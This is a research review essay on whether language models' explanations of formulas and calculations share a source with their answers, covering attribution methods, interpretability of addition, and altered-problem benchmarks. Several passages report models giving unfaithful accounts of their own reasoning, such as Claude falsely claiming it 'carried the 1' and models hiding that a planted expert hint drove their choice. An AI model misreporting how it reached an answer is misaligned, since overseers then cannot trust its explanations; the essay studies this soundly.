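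Here too, the researcher would have to ask for the explanation in a separate run, or documents that helped the model read the formula could count toward the explanation. She would also need a control, because any two texts about handshakes will share some influential documents. She could compare the formula's ranking with the ranking for an explanation of why people shake hands at all. If the formula's ranking overlaps with that one at least as much as with the ranking for the double-count explanation, the overlap probably comes from the topic.

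The test would require a model with public training data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) identifies Olmo 3 as the only open-weight reasoning model with a full record of its later training, including saved versions from each phase. Memory would limit the number of questions. Ruis and colleagues could handle only about 80 at a time because they had to store a gradient for each output, and storing two per question would cut that to about 40.

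No one appears to have published this comparison for formulas and explanations. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) describes a method that divides influence among the tokens of training examples. The method can show which part of a worked solution helped a model, but not which part of the model's answer benefited.

In the most closely related study, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had models answer a question and then give the probability that their answer was correct. For each reply, they found ten training documents worded similarly to the question and answer, and ten worded similarly to the request for a probability. They then estimated which documents had more influence on the stated probability.

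Documents about the content had more influence than documents about confidence in about 59% of comparisons for OLMo2-7B (a ratio of 1.42 to 1), 54% for OLMo-7B (1.16 to 1) and 44% for OLMo2-13B (0.78 to 1). A model may therefore learn to state its confidence partly from texts that have nothing to do with the question, as it might learn to explain from texts that have nothing to do with the formula. But the percentages are all fairly close to half, and Xia and colleagues note that one document can belong to both groups. They also compared two groups of documents for one output, whereas the test for formulas would compare two outputs across one set of documents.

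### What an overlap could mean

If the same documents ranked highly for both the formula and the explanation, that would be evidence against separate matches, but it would not distinguish a joint match from a shared process. A page that prints n(n-1)/2 with the double-counting argument could top both rankings because the model stored the formula and argument as a unit, or because the page helped the model learn to count pairs, an ability it now uses for both.

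The other documents in the rankings might help distinguish a joint match from a general rule. If a few pages about handshakes dominate, a joint match is more likely. A general rule becomes more plausible if the rankings include many documents about fixtures, dots and committees, and the same documents recur for other counting problems. Even then, the model might have stored a familiar formula with a familiar explanation, since textbooks print the two together in all those settings.

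Different document rankings for the formula and the explanation would not prove that they came from separate matches either. A model could work out that each pair shakes hands once and use that result for both, but have learned to write algebra from code and explanations from textbooks. The code and textbooks could then dominate the two rankings and hide the common source.

These ambiguities arise because influence functions concern how training produced the weights, not what the model computes when it answers. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes several claims that researchers might make from influence scores and sets out the evidence each requires. The scores can support a claim about which data contributed, but a claim about how the data shaped the model's computation needs a separately validated account that connects the data, the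 internal state and the behavior.

### How far to trust the rankings

The rankings may also misidentify which documents contributed. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small models, the first on a full set of texts and the second on the same set without the sentences relevant to a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For facts and patterns that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

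On average the scores pointed in the right direction, but results for individual questions varied. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for one grammatical pattern contained that pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one. A similar test on the handshake problem might rank pages highly because they mention handshakes, even if they contain neither the formula nor a reason for it.

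Some of those results may be correct, since a sentence can influence an answer without containing it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that the documents that state a fact are not always the ones that most influence a model's answer. An ordinary word-matching search was better than the paper's influence method at finding documents that state the fact. So a researcher can't check an influence ranking just by looking for documents that contain the right formula.

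Influence functions have particular trouble with common knowledge. If thousands of pages print n(n-1)/2, removing one changes almost nothing, although removing them all might change a great deal. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this redundancy among the method's weaknesses. The paper checks its rankings against 270 small models trained with different groups of sentences removed, but cautions that the scores still don't predict how large a removal's effect will be.

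Attribution results also depend on the method used. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models. The methods fell into families based on whether they used gradients, the model's internal state, a separate program's measure of similar meaning, or shared words. Different families generally produced very different rankings. On mathematical data, documents that a method treated as similar often shared a way of breaking down a problem or a style of prompt. The rankings for a formula and an explanation might therefore overlap only because both came from similarly textbook-like replies.

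One remedy is to include documents that resemble a true source but lack the relevant content. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and their variants, then tried to trace the models' answers to the right article. The variants included "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best standard search put a true source in its top ten for 37.3% of answers, while a program trained to reject anti-documents did so for 52.2%. For handshakes, an anti-document could keep the formula and the usual vocabulary but replace the double count with a false reason. If such a page scored as highly for the explanation as the original, the ranking would reflect the wording rather than the argument.

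The best check is still to remove documents and retrain the model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* for four generated passages, using a small model trained on about 2 million tokens of literature. For each of several methods, they removed up to 100 of the training passages it ranked highest. Removing those chosen by their own method made the generated passages least probable, which is direct evidence that those training passages mattered.

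A similar experiment could remove every document that gives the pair-counting formula without a reason from the training data in one run, and every document that gives the reason without the formula in another. If each removal weakened only the corresponding output, that would be much stronger evidence of separate storage than two different rankings. The experiment would need a model small enough to train repeatedly but capable enough to explain a formula. Removing the documents might also have little effect. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, their models' accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points, from about 20%.

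## Cases in which explaining and calculating come apart

Without retraining a model, researchers can look for cases in which it explains one method but uses another, or explains a method well but fails to carry it out. These mismatches could occur because the explanation and the answer come from separate processes, but they can also have other causes.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "36+59=". They replaced parts of the model with an approximate substitute made of 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They drew a graph of the features that influenced the answer. To see how each feature contributed to addition, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of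 two numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph contained two parallel paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 led to a feature for that pair, which worked like an entry in a memorized addition table and favored sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together gave 95.

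The researchers also asked for the sum in a conversation, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But the graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same set of features as before.

The reply was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but it was wrong about the carry. In the school method, carrying the 1 turns 8 tens into 9. The model instead got the 9 tens from its rough estimate of 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85.

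Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but that training shaped its method of adding directly, without any text describing that method to it. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic writes more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference in how the model learned the two skills.

The graph is good evidence that the model's explanation of how it added was false, but it doesn't show how the model produced that explanation. The researchers traced what influenced "95" but didn't trace what influenced "carried the 1". The model could have recalled a standard description of carrying, or constructed one from the three numbers in its context. Even if it learned to explain and to add in different ways, the two abilities could share parts.

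Calculating and explaining might share the feature for 6 and 9. This feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year of volume 36. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model uses the feature for 6 and 9 to date a journal, it may well use it again to write "6+9=15" in an explanation. Tracing the influences on that 15 would test this.

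Carrying is still a valid justification for the number 95. But a model can write a formula such as n(n-1)/2 without doing any arithmetic, so how it adds is weak evidence of how it finds formulas.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* calls their evidence suggestive but not definitive. One well-supported case is enough to show that a model's fluent account of how it reached an answer can be false, but not how often this happens or whether it also happens when the model writes its working before the answer, as it did for a square root and a cosine in the same study.

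### Other ways that models add

Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that rises as it turns. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, somewhat like adding hours on a clock face.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026), a paper from the AI company Goodfire, examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

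Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that Llama splits a sum like 6 + 8 into several small sums of remainders and does them at the same time. The total, 14, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. Remainders for larger divisors, up to 100, are less precise but indicate the size of the total. Llama therefore seems to find the last digit and the approximate size in parallel, much as Claude does, and neither account includes a carried 1.

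To test this account, Feucht and colleagues patched the internal state from a question about months into an unrelated sum. In more than 60% of these tests, the model gave the total they predicted, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. They could also change the month in an answer by directly altering the signals for the remainders, but only if they made those signals many times stronger than normal. For this reason, Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete".

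Some models do represent something like a carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model's internal states grouped by the digit it was about to write, and within each group by whether the carry from the right was 0, 1 or 2.

The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before it writes the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, which contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the carry is 1. When this quantity is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can change the carry.

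Being able to read a carry from a model's internal state doesn't prove that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that simple programs could read carries from the internal state of Olmo-3-7B. It then describes attempts to switch a carry on or off in 64 pairs of problems, where success meant changing one digit of the answer and no others. The better of two methods succeeded in 12.5% of cases with the fully trained model, and direct patching never succeeded. The model may not use the carries in that form, or the edits may have been in the wrong places.

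Larger models' mistakes provide indirect evidence about how they add. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes involved "close carries": the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. The school method makes 10 no harder to carry than 17, but a rough estimate makes 10 harder because it is right at the threshold for carrying. Most mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came instead from lining up the two numbers wrongly.

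The method can depend on technical details of training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the circular representations formed. When each number was a single token, the result also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a transformer that adds pairs of digits, computes the carries and uses them, so "I carried the 1" would be a roughly true explanation from that model.

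This variety supports part of Lindsey and colleagues' inference. Every model reads about carrying in textbooks, but textbooks don't describe the method a particular model learned in training. If a model's reports of how it calculates come from such texts, they will be true only when its method happens to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a similar result for another kind of self-report. Models could predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks tokens, no better than they could predict that of other models.

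Training might narrow the gap between how a model calculates and how it explains its calculations. Li and colleagues trained copies of Llama to describe Llama's features. The copies did better than another model with the same training, and needed only 0.8% of the data to match a simpler comparison method. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes that such results are introspection, since a model already works with its own representations and a different model would first have to learn to translate them. Either way, a model that falsely reports carrying may do so because of what developers trained it to do, rather than because of a fixed limit.

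### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a related gap between explaining a concept and using it, across many concepts. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme. They call this "potemkin understanding". They argue that exams can test people's understanding with a few questions because people who can define a concept well can normally also use it. The same inference would fail for a model that can define a concept but not use it.

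They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models then had to say whether an example fitted a concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed to use it at these rates:

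| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | About 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The paper reports 55% for classification because it doubles the error rate on that task, so that 100% corresponds to guessing between two options.

The researchers also tested whether the models were consistently mistaken about a concept or contradicted themselves. They asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example of the concept. Models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. (The paper reports these figures doubled as well.) In another test, models wrote new questions related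 to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades differed from those expected.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticizes the study for having no human comparison group. Students also memorize definitions they can't apply, so the human failure rate isn't zero, though according to the post it probably isn't as high as 20 or 30%. The post also objects to the doubled figures and to the use of Reddit comments as examples of psychological biases. Its corrected table mistakenly also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the paper had not doubled.

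Mancoridis and colleagues address the likely objection that asking for a single definition of a concept is too easy a test of understanding. They simulated a stricter test that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed it were only modestly better at using the concept elsewhere.

A bigger problem for the question of separate sources is that the models almost always gave correct definitions. If defining a concept and using it depended on the same knowledge, models should fail more often on concepts they had defined wrongly. But 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct, which leaves only 13 wrong ones, too few for a useful comparison. Writing a poem also takes skills that defining a rhyme scheme doesn't, such as finding a word with the right sound and meaning, so GPT-4o could have used the same representation of ABAB for both tasks and still failed to find a rhyme.

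The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and no one appears to have repeated it on 2026 models. The o3-mini result is a reason not to assume that the old self-contradiction rates still hold. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the test with newly written questions, so reasoning before answering did not improve every measure.

Models can also be better at carrying out a process than at explaining it. *TempoBench* (2025) had leading models simulate a system step by step and identify which conditions caused a given result. All got at least 75% of the simulation steps right, and the best got 96%, but they did worse at identifying causes. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the true causes on one task, but only about half of the conditions they named were causes.

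### Instructions and calculations inside the model

These gaps may arise because models store instructions and calculations in different places. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that models have a "computational split-brain syndrome", in which they can describe a procedure perfectly but can't follow it reliably. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, but reached the right conclusion when asked to explain how to compare decimals.

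Zhang looked for a split between explaining and calculating inside LLaMA2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, by giving it 250 arithmetic problems, each written in three forms. For 56 × 76, the first form explained how to multiply the numbers by breaking one of them into smaller numbers, the second was the equation "56 × 76 = 4256", and the third was a story about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, 4256 in total. Zhang compared the model's average internal states for the three forms. The explanations formed a separate group, while the stories were closer to the equations.

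The stories are in ordinary English but fall in the same group as the equations, so the split is not simply between words and symbols. It could reflect a difference in content, since the equations and the stories both state the product, while the instructions that Zhang quotes begin to describe a procedure. A fairer comparison would include instructions that end with the result.

Distance between average internal states is also weak evidence that the computations are separate. Questions about months look very different from plain sums, but Llama uses the same 28 neurons for both. Zhang measured the model's internal states while it read finished texts, and did not alter those states to see whether its explanations or answers would change.

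Zhang also argues that such models cannot execute calculations reliably. When a model reads "43 × 78 =", the parts of each layer that combine tokens can only mix information already in the tokens, so other parts must supply 3354. Those parts can't compute exact products for all numbers, and Zhang concludes that they instead store results memorized during training.

This argument has several problems. A model doesn't need to represent the product exactly, because it only has to make the right token the most probable one. Zhang wrongly places multiplication outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Llama also uses the same addition neurons for plain sums and for calculations with months and weekdays, which a table of memorized results would not explain.

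Even if the argument were sound, it would apply only to models that answer without tools or written steps, as Zhang acknowledges. The paper cites a proof that writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what a transformer can compute.

By February 2026, as Bie and colleagues note, models had won medals in international mathematics competitions and proved new lemmas. Such work requires many correct symbolic steps in a row, so these results count against the idea that models are generally incapable of symbolic work. The same models still made mistakes when they had to add long numbers and write only the answer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code largely avoided these mistakes.

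More reasoning also helped newer models follow a process. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing. On its hard problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.5% at medium reasoning effort and 69% at the highest setting. On easy problems it scored above 90% at both. Models still execute some tasks unreliably, but how unreliably depends on the model, the problem and how much the model can write before it answers.

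### What a gap can establish

Suppose a model correctly explains that the handshake total must be halved, but answers 90 instead of 45 for ten people. Whatever produced the explanation was not enough to produce the right answer. The explanation and the answer might come from separate pattern matches, or they might both use the same result about the handshakes, which the model mishandled only when calculating the answer.

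Feucht and colleagues found late mistakes of this kind in Llama. When the model gave the wrong month, for example for "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had computed the right total in 63% of the tests. An explanation based on this total could correctly include 10 + 20 = 30, even though the model failed to convert 30 to June. The correct explanation and the wrong answer would then depend on the same intermediate result.

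An explanation that leaves out a known cause of the answer is similarly hard to interpret. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, they hardly ever mentioned the expert. The explanation may have had nothing to do with what caused the answer, or the expert's opinion may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh points out that we can't distinguish these possibilities from the text alone.

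Even when a model gets both the formula and the explanation right, they may not come from the same process. A better model may have learned to match each one reliably to a separate familiar pattern. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan and bid under different economic rules, describes a related failure in leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5. The models wrote up their decisions as solved mathematics problems, sometimes with a formally correct derivation for the wrong set of rules. They could have done this by matching the formula and explanation together to a familiar pattern, or by reasoning carefully from a misreading of the rules. Checking only whether the derivation supported its conclusion would not reveal the error.

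## Changing the problem to see whether formula and explanation change together

A small change to a famous problem can make the familiar formula wrong while leaving most of the wording the same. Researchers can then check whether the model adjusts both its formula and its explanation. Anyone who can prompt the model can run this test, since it doesn't require the model's internal state or training data.

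### The paired-problem test

The researcher starts with a problem that many textbooks solve, such as the handshake problem, and writes several variants of it. Some change the formula but keep most of the wording, as the presents problem does. Others keep the formula but use a setting rarely found in textbooks, such as a harbor where a rope connects each pair of buoys. With n buoys, there are n(n-1)/2 ropes. A model that works from the structure of the problem should change its formula for the presents and keep it for the ropes, while a model that matches wording may wrongly halve the number of presents and get the ropes wrong too.

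She asks for the formula and the explanation in separate runs, and she has to word the request for an explanation carefully. "Why do we divide by two?" gives away part of the formula, and for presents it wrongly assumes a division by two. It is safer to ask the model to describe in words how to count the presents, without writing a formula or a number. Even when asked only for an explanation, a model may first write the formula in its hidden reasoning. The test therefore works best on models whose reasoning the researcher can turn off or at least read in full, which excludes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

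For each partner problem, she records whether the formula and the explanation differ from those the model gave for handshakes. Formulas are easy to compare once she has simplified the algebra. To compare explanations, she needs a rule fixed in advance, such as checking for a claim that the total counts anything twice, and a grader who hasn't seen the formula. It helps to score the halving and the n-1 separately, because the presents problem should change only the halving and the couples problem only the n-1, and an explanation is unlikely to change in exactly the right place by luck. She should also run each request several times, because one odd reply could look like a change.

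### Four possible outcomes

For the presents problem, the results could be as follows.

| Outcome | Formula | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both change | n(n-1) | Anna's present to Ben and Ben's to Anna are two presents |
| Neither changes | n(n-1)/2 | The total counts each present twice |
| Only the formula changes | n(n-1) | The total counts each present twice |
| Only the explanation changes | n(n-1)/2 | Anna's present to Ben and Ben's to Anna are two presents |

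If both change, the obvious reading is that they share a process, in which the model worked out in each run that giving and receiving are different. But the model could also have silently derived the formula from the explanation, or settled on a formula without writing it and composed the explanation to fit. Recall could also account for the change if the model has read about exchanging presents, which a textbook that covers handshakes may well include. The problem with guests who arrive in threes is a better test because fewer books will have printed n(n-3)/2.

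If neither the formula nor the explanation changes, the model has probably matched the question to the handshake problem, but this result doesn't show whether one match produced both or each came from a separate match. The model might also have taken "exchange presents" to mean one event per pair and reasoned correctly from that misreading. The researcher can check for this by asking it, in another run, how many presents Anna and Ben give each other in total.

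The strongest sign that the formula and explanation come from separate processes is that only one of them changes when the problem does. If the model stops halving but still explains that the total counts each present twice, whatever corrected the formula did not affect the explanation. But a shared process can also produce a mismatch by going wrong at the end, as when Llama computed the right total but named the wrong month. Similarly, a model could work out that order matters but write "/2" out of habit. To rule that out, the mismatch would have to recur over many problems, sometimes with only the formula changing and sometimes only the explanation.

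Something similar can happen within a single reply. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = -827, and gives the correct answer, x = 73, in the next line. The working was in the model's context, but the correct answer must have come from somewhere else.

### Correlation and difficulty

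Because separate runs of one prompt vary independently, the evidence has to come from comparing many problems. Suppose a researcher tests 100 changed problems and gets these results, which are invented:

| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Formula changes | 58 | 2 |
| Formula stays the same | 2 | 38 |

The formula changes in 60 problems and so does the explanation. If they were independent, both would change in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the problems, or 36 of them, but both change in 58. The correlation is

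(0.58 - 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.22 / 0.24 = 0.92,

where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always change together.

This correlation is weaker evidence of a common source than it looks, because differences in difficulty could also produce it. Suppose 60 of the problems are easy and 40 are hard, and both outputs always change on the easy problems and never on the hard ones. The correlation is then exactly 1, even if the formula and the explanation come from two unrelated matches that each work on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

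A slightly less extreme version reproduces the invented results. If the formula and the explanation each change on 59 of the 60 easy problems and 1 of the 40 hard ones, independently of each other within each group, then each changes on 60 problems overall. We would expect both to change on 60 × (59/60)² + 40 × (1/40)² = 58.04 problems. So difficulty alone could produce the whole correlation of 0.92.

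The researcher therefore has to hold difficulty fixed. Sorting the problems into rough groups won't fully do that, but comparing the mistakes can help. On the couples problem, a model might subtract one handshake per person instead of one per couple, which gives 35 for ten people rather than 40. Or it might forget to halve, which gives 80. Difficulty can explain why the formula and the explanation both go wrong, but not why they would contain the same mistake. If they shared a mistake on many problems where several different mistakes are easy to make, a common source would be much more likely.

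### Altered competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test with altered problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of American high school competition problems. The simple version changed details such as the numbers but could still be solved by the original method. The hard version changed about as little of the text, but the original method no longer worked. Both versions had a different answer from the original. The researchers then tested 18 models on the problems. The models wrote out their working and had no tools.

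| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple edits mostly made little difference, but some smaller models showed signs of having stored solutions. MetaMath-13B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from the public training set of MATH, but only 7% after a simple edit. On problems from the test set, it scored 5% before the edit and 8% after.

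The drop on the hard edits is larger, but it combines two causes. A model may apply the old method where it no longer works, or it may recognize that it needs a new method but fail to carry it out, since the hard versions also require more skill. To separate these, Huang and colleagues read wrong answers to problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a kind of memorization, in which the model applies a learned technique without checking that it still fits. These estimates are based on only 20 errors.

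One of their examples depends on order, like the presents problem. Ten people sit at a round table, and an organizer picks three at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which is true for a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that all three must sit consecutively, which is true but not enough, and answered 1/12. Its reasoning and answer were both the same as for the original problem. The model was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten errors were of this kind.

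In another example, the original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, while the altered one changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. o1-mini adapted its working to the new equation and correctly found 10 and 13, but then gave both as its answer, as the original question would have required. It made this mistake in five of 20 attempts.

Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the hard version. Because the model faces the same hard problem with and without this example, the problem's difficulty can't explain a difference in results. The example fixed 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also caused errors on some problems they had solved without it. The net gain was under five points for most models. The original solution can therefore mislead a model that is able to solve the hard version.

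None of this directly tests whether a formula and its explanation have separate sources. The models wrote their working and their answer in a single run, and the accuracy figures measure only the answers. Researchers could reuse the 279 pairs to test this directly by asking the models for the method and the result separately.

### How newer models do

No one appears to have published MATH-Perturb results for models released in 2026. Huang and colleagues mention models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the notes to their leaderboard.

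Most later tests change the wording more than the method. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), for example, rewrites high school problems without altering their content. In its tests, accuracy fell by 9% to 11% for the smaller of its 34 models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues had experts disguise 400 olympiad problems by renaming objects, changing numbers, adding distractions or rewriting the equations. One edit replaces three positive numbers x, y and z with a+b-c, b+c-a and c+a-b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. The new problem is mathematically equivalent, but a model that relied on the look of the original would no longer recognize it. Every model did worse on the disguised problems than on the originals. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on the disguised set, and a version of Gemini Deep Think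 scored 80.0% there. The disguises add steps, so some of the drop may again be due to difficulty.

The newest models are far stronger. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports results on 100 questions from a workshop. In the first round, 41 of them were not solved by any model. Four months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. Models this capable would very probably beat o1-mini's 78.5% on the hard edits, but we don't know how many of their errors would still come from applying a familiar method to a problem it doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues predicted that such errors would become more prominent as models stopped making ordinary mistakes. In the 2026 bidding study, leading models correctly derived results for the wrong set of rules, which suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared.

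### Training on one question and testing on its twin

A researcher can only guess which of a commercial model's training texts a question resembles. To avoid guessing, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) trained a model themselves in *CausalFlip*. They wrote pairs of questions about cause and effect with similar wording and opposite answers, then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on one question from each pair and tested it on the other.

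In one pair, the answer to "Do higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season?" is no, and the answer to "Does the monsoon season cause both higher umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. Other pairs use the same sentence patterns but reverse the answers. For instance, typing practice does improve typing speed during city budget week, so the first answer is yes. The model therefore can't answer correctly from the sentence pattern alone.

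On questions like these, where one event may be the common cause of two others, the model scored 52.9% before training and 52.4% after training on answers alone. When the training examples also included a short line of causal reasoning before each answer, it scored 89.2%. The gain was smaller for chains, in which one event causes a second, which causes a third. On these, the model scored 63.9% after training on answers alone and 69.0% after training with reasoning.

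Wang and colleagues conclude that the answer-only model relied on wording, but its score of 52.4% looks more like guessing. A model that copied the answer of the most similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong, because that question, the twin, always has the opposite answer. It is also unclear what the model trained on reasoning lines learned from them. The lines follow a few fixed templates, so the model may have learned to sort questions into types and reproduce the template and answer that go together. That would be a joint match, combined with some real knowledge about monsoons and umbrellas.

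The researchers scored only the final yes or no, so a model could have reached a right answer through wrong reasoning. But their design would work well for formulas. Someone could train a small model on the handshake problem and its explanation, test it on the presents problem, and score the formula and the explanation in separate runs. Because they chose the training data, they would know exactly which familiar solution the model could match.

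### Redefining a term

Changing what a word means also ensures that no stored answer fits. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CogMath* as one of nine tests on seven models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5. For example, a problem might define the area of a triangle as four times the sum of its sides, so that a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has an area of 48 instead of 6. A handshake problem could state that each handshake counts once for every person in it, which makes the formula n(n-1).

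For each test, the researchers took the problems a model had originally solved and measured the share it also passed in the new form. The stronger models did notably badly when a problem redefined a term. Yet nearly all the models did well at explaining a step in the original problem's solution. Liu and colleagues infer that models memorize knowledge and apply it rigidly. We would also expect this contrast if explanations of familiar steps came from familiar texts, though the comparison is between explanations of the original problem and answers to a changed one. A redefinition is also a poor test of explanation, since "because the problem defines it that way" is a complete justification.

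In two of the other tests, the researchers removed a necessary condition or scrambled the words of each clause, and counted the original answer as a failure. If a question leaves out how many people are in the room and the model still answers 45, it must have supplied the number ten from memory. Scrambling is less conclusive, because a good reader can often put the words back in order. That may be part of why GPT-4 did worse than two small Llama models here.

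GPT-4 answered 75.8% of the MATH problems correctly but had truly mastered only 39.3%, where mastering a problem meant passing all nine tests on it. That low overall score doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 did poorly on each test, since a model that passed each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass all nine only 39% of the time. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 are also several generations old.

### Planting a wrong formula

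A researcher can also change the formula instead of the problem. She asks about presents, replaces the model's reply with n(n-1)/2, and asks why that formula is right. The planted formula appears as the model's own earlier answer. The model's usual way of finding formulas did not produce it, so any defense of it must come from reading the formula and the question. No published study seems to do exactly this with formulas, but several come close.

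Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, borrowed the idea from psychology, where experimenters have secretly swapped people's choices and asked them to justify the ones they hadn't made. He had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies, then showed them the other reply as their choice. They missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star and, after the swap, praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

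Wu also asked 15 language models to choose between two replies and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first chose a reply for steering the discussion toward practical steps. After being told it had chosen the other one, it criticized the same reply for going off on a confusing tangent.

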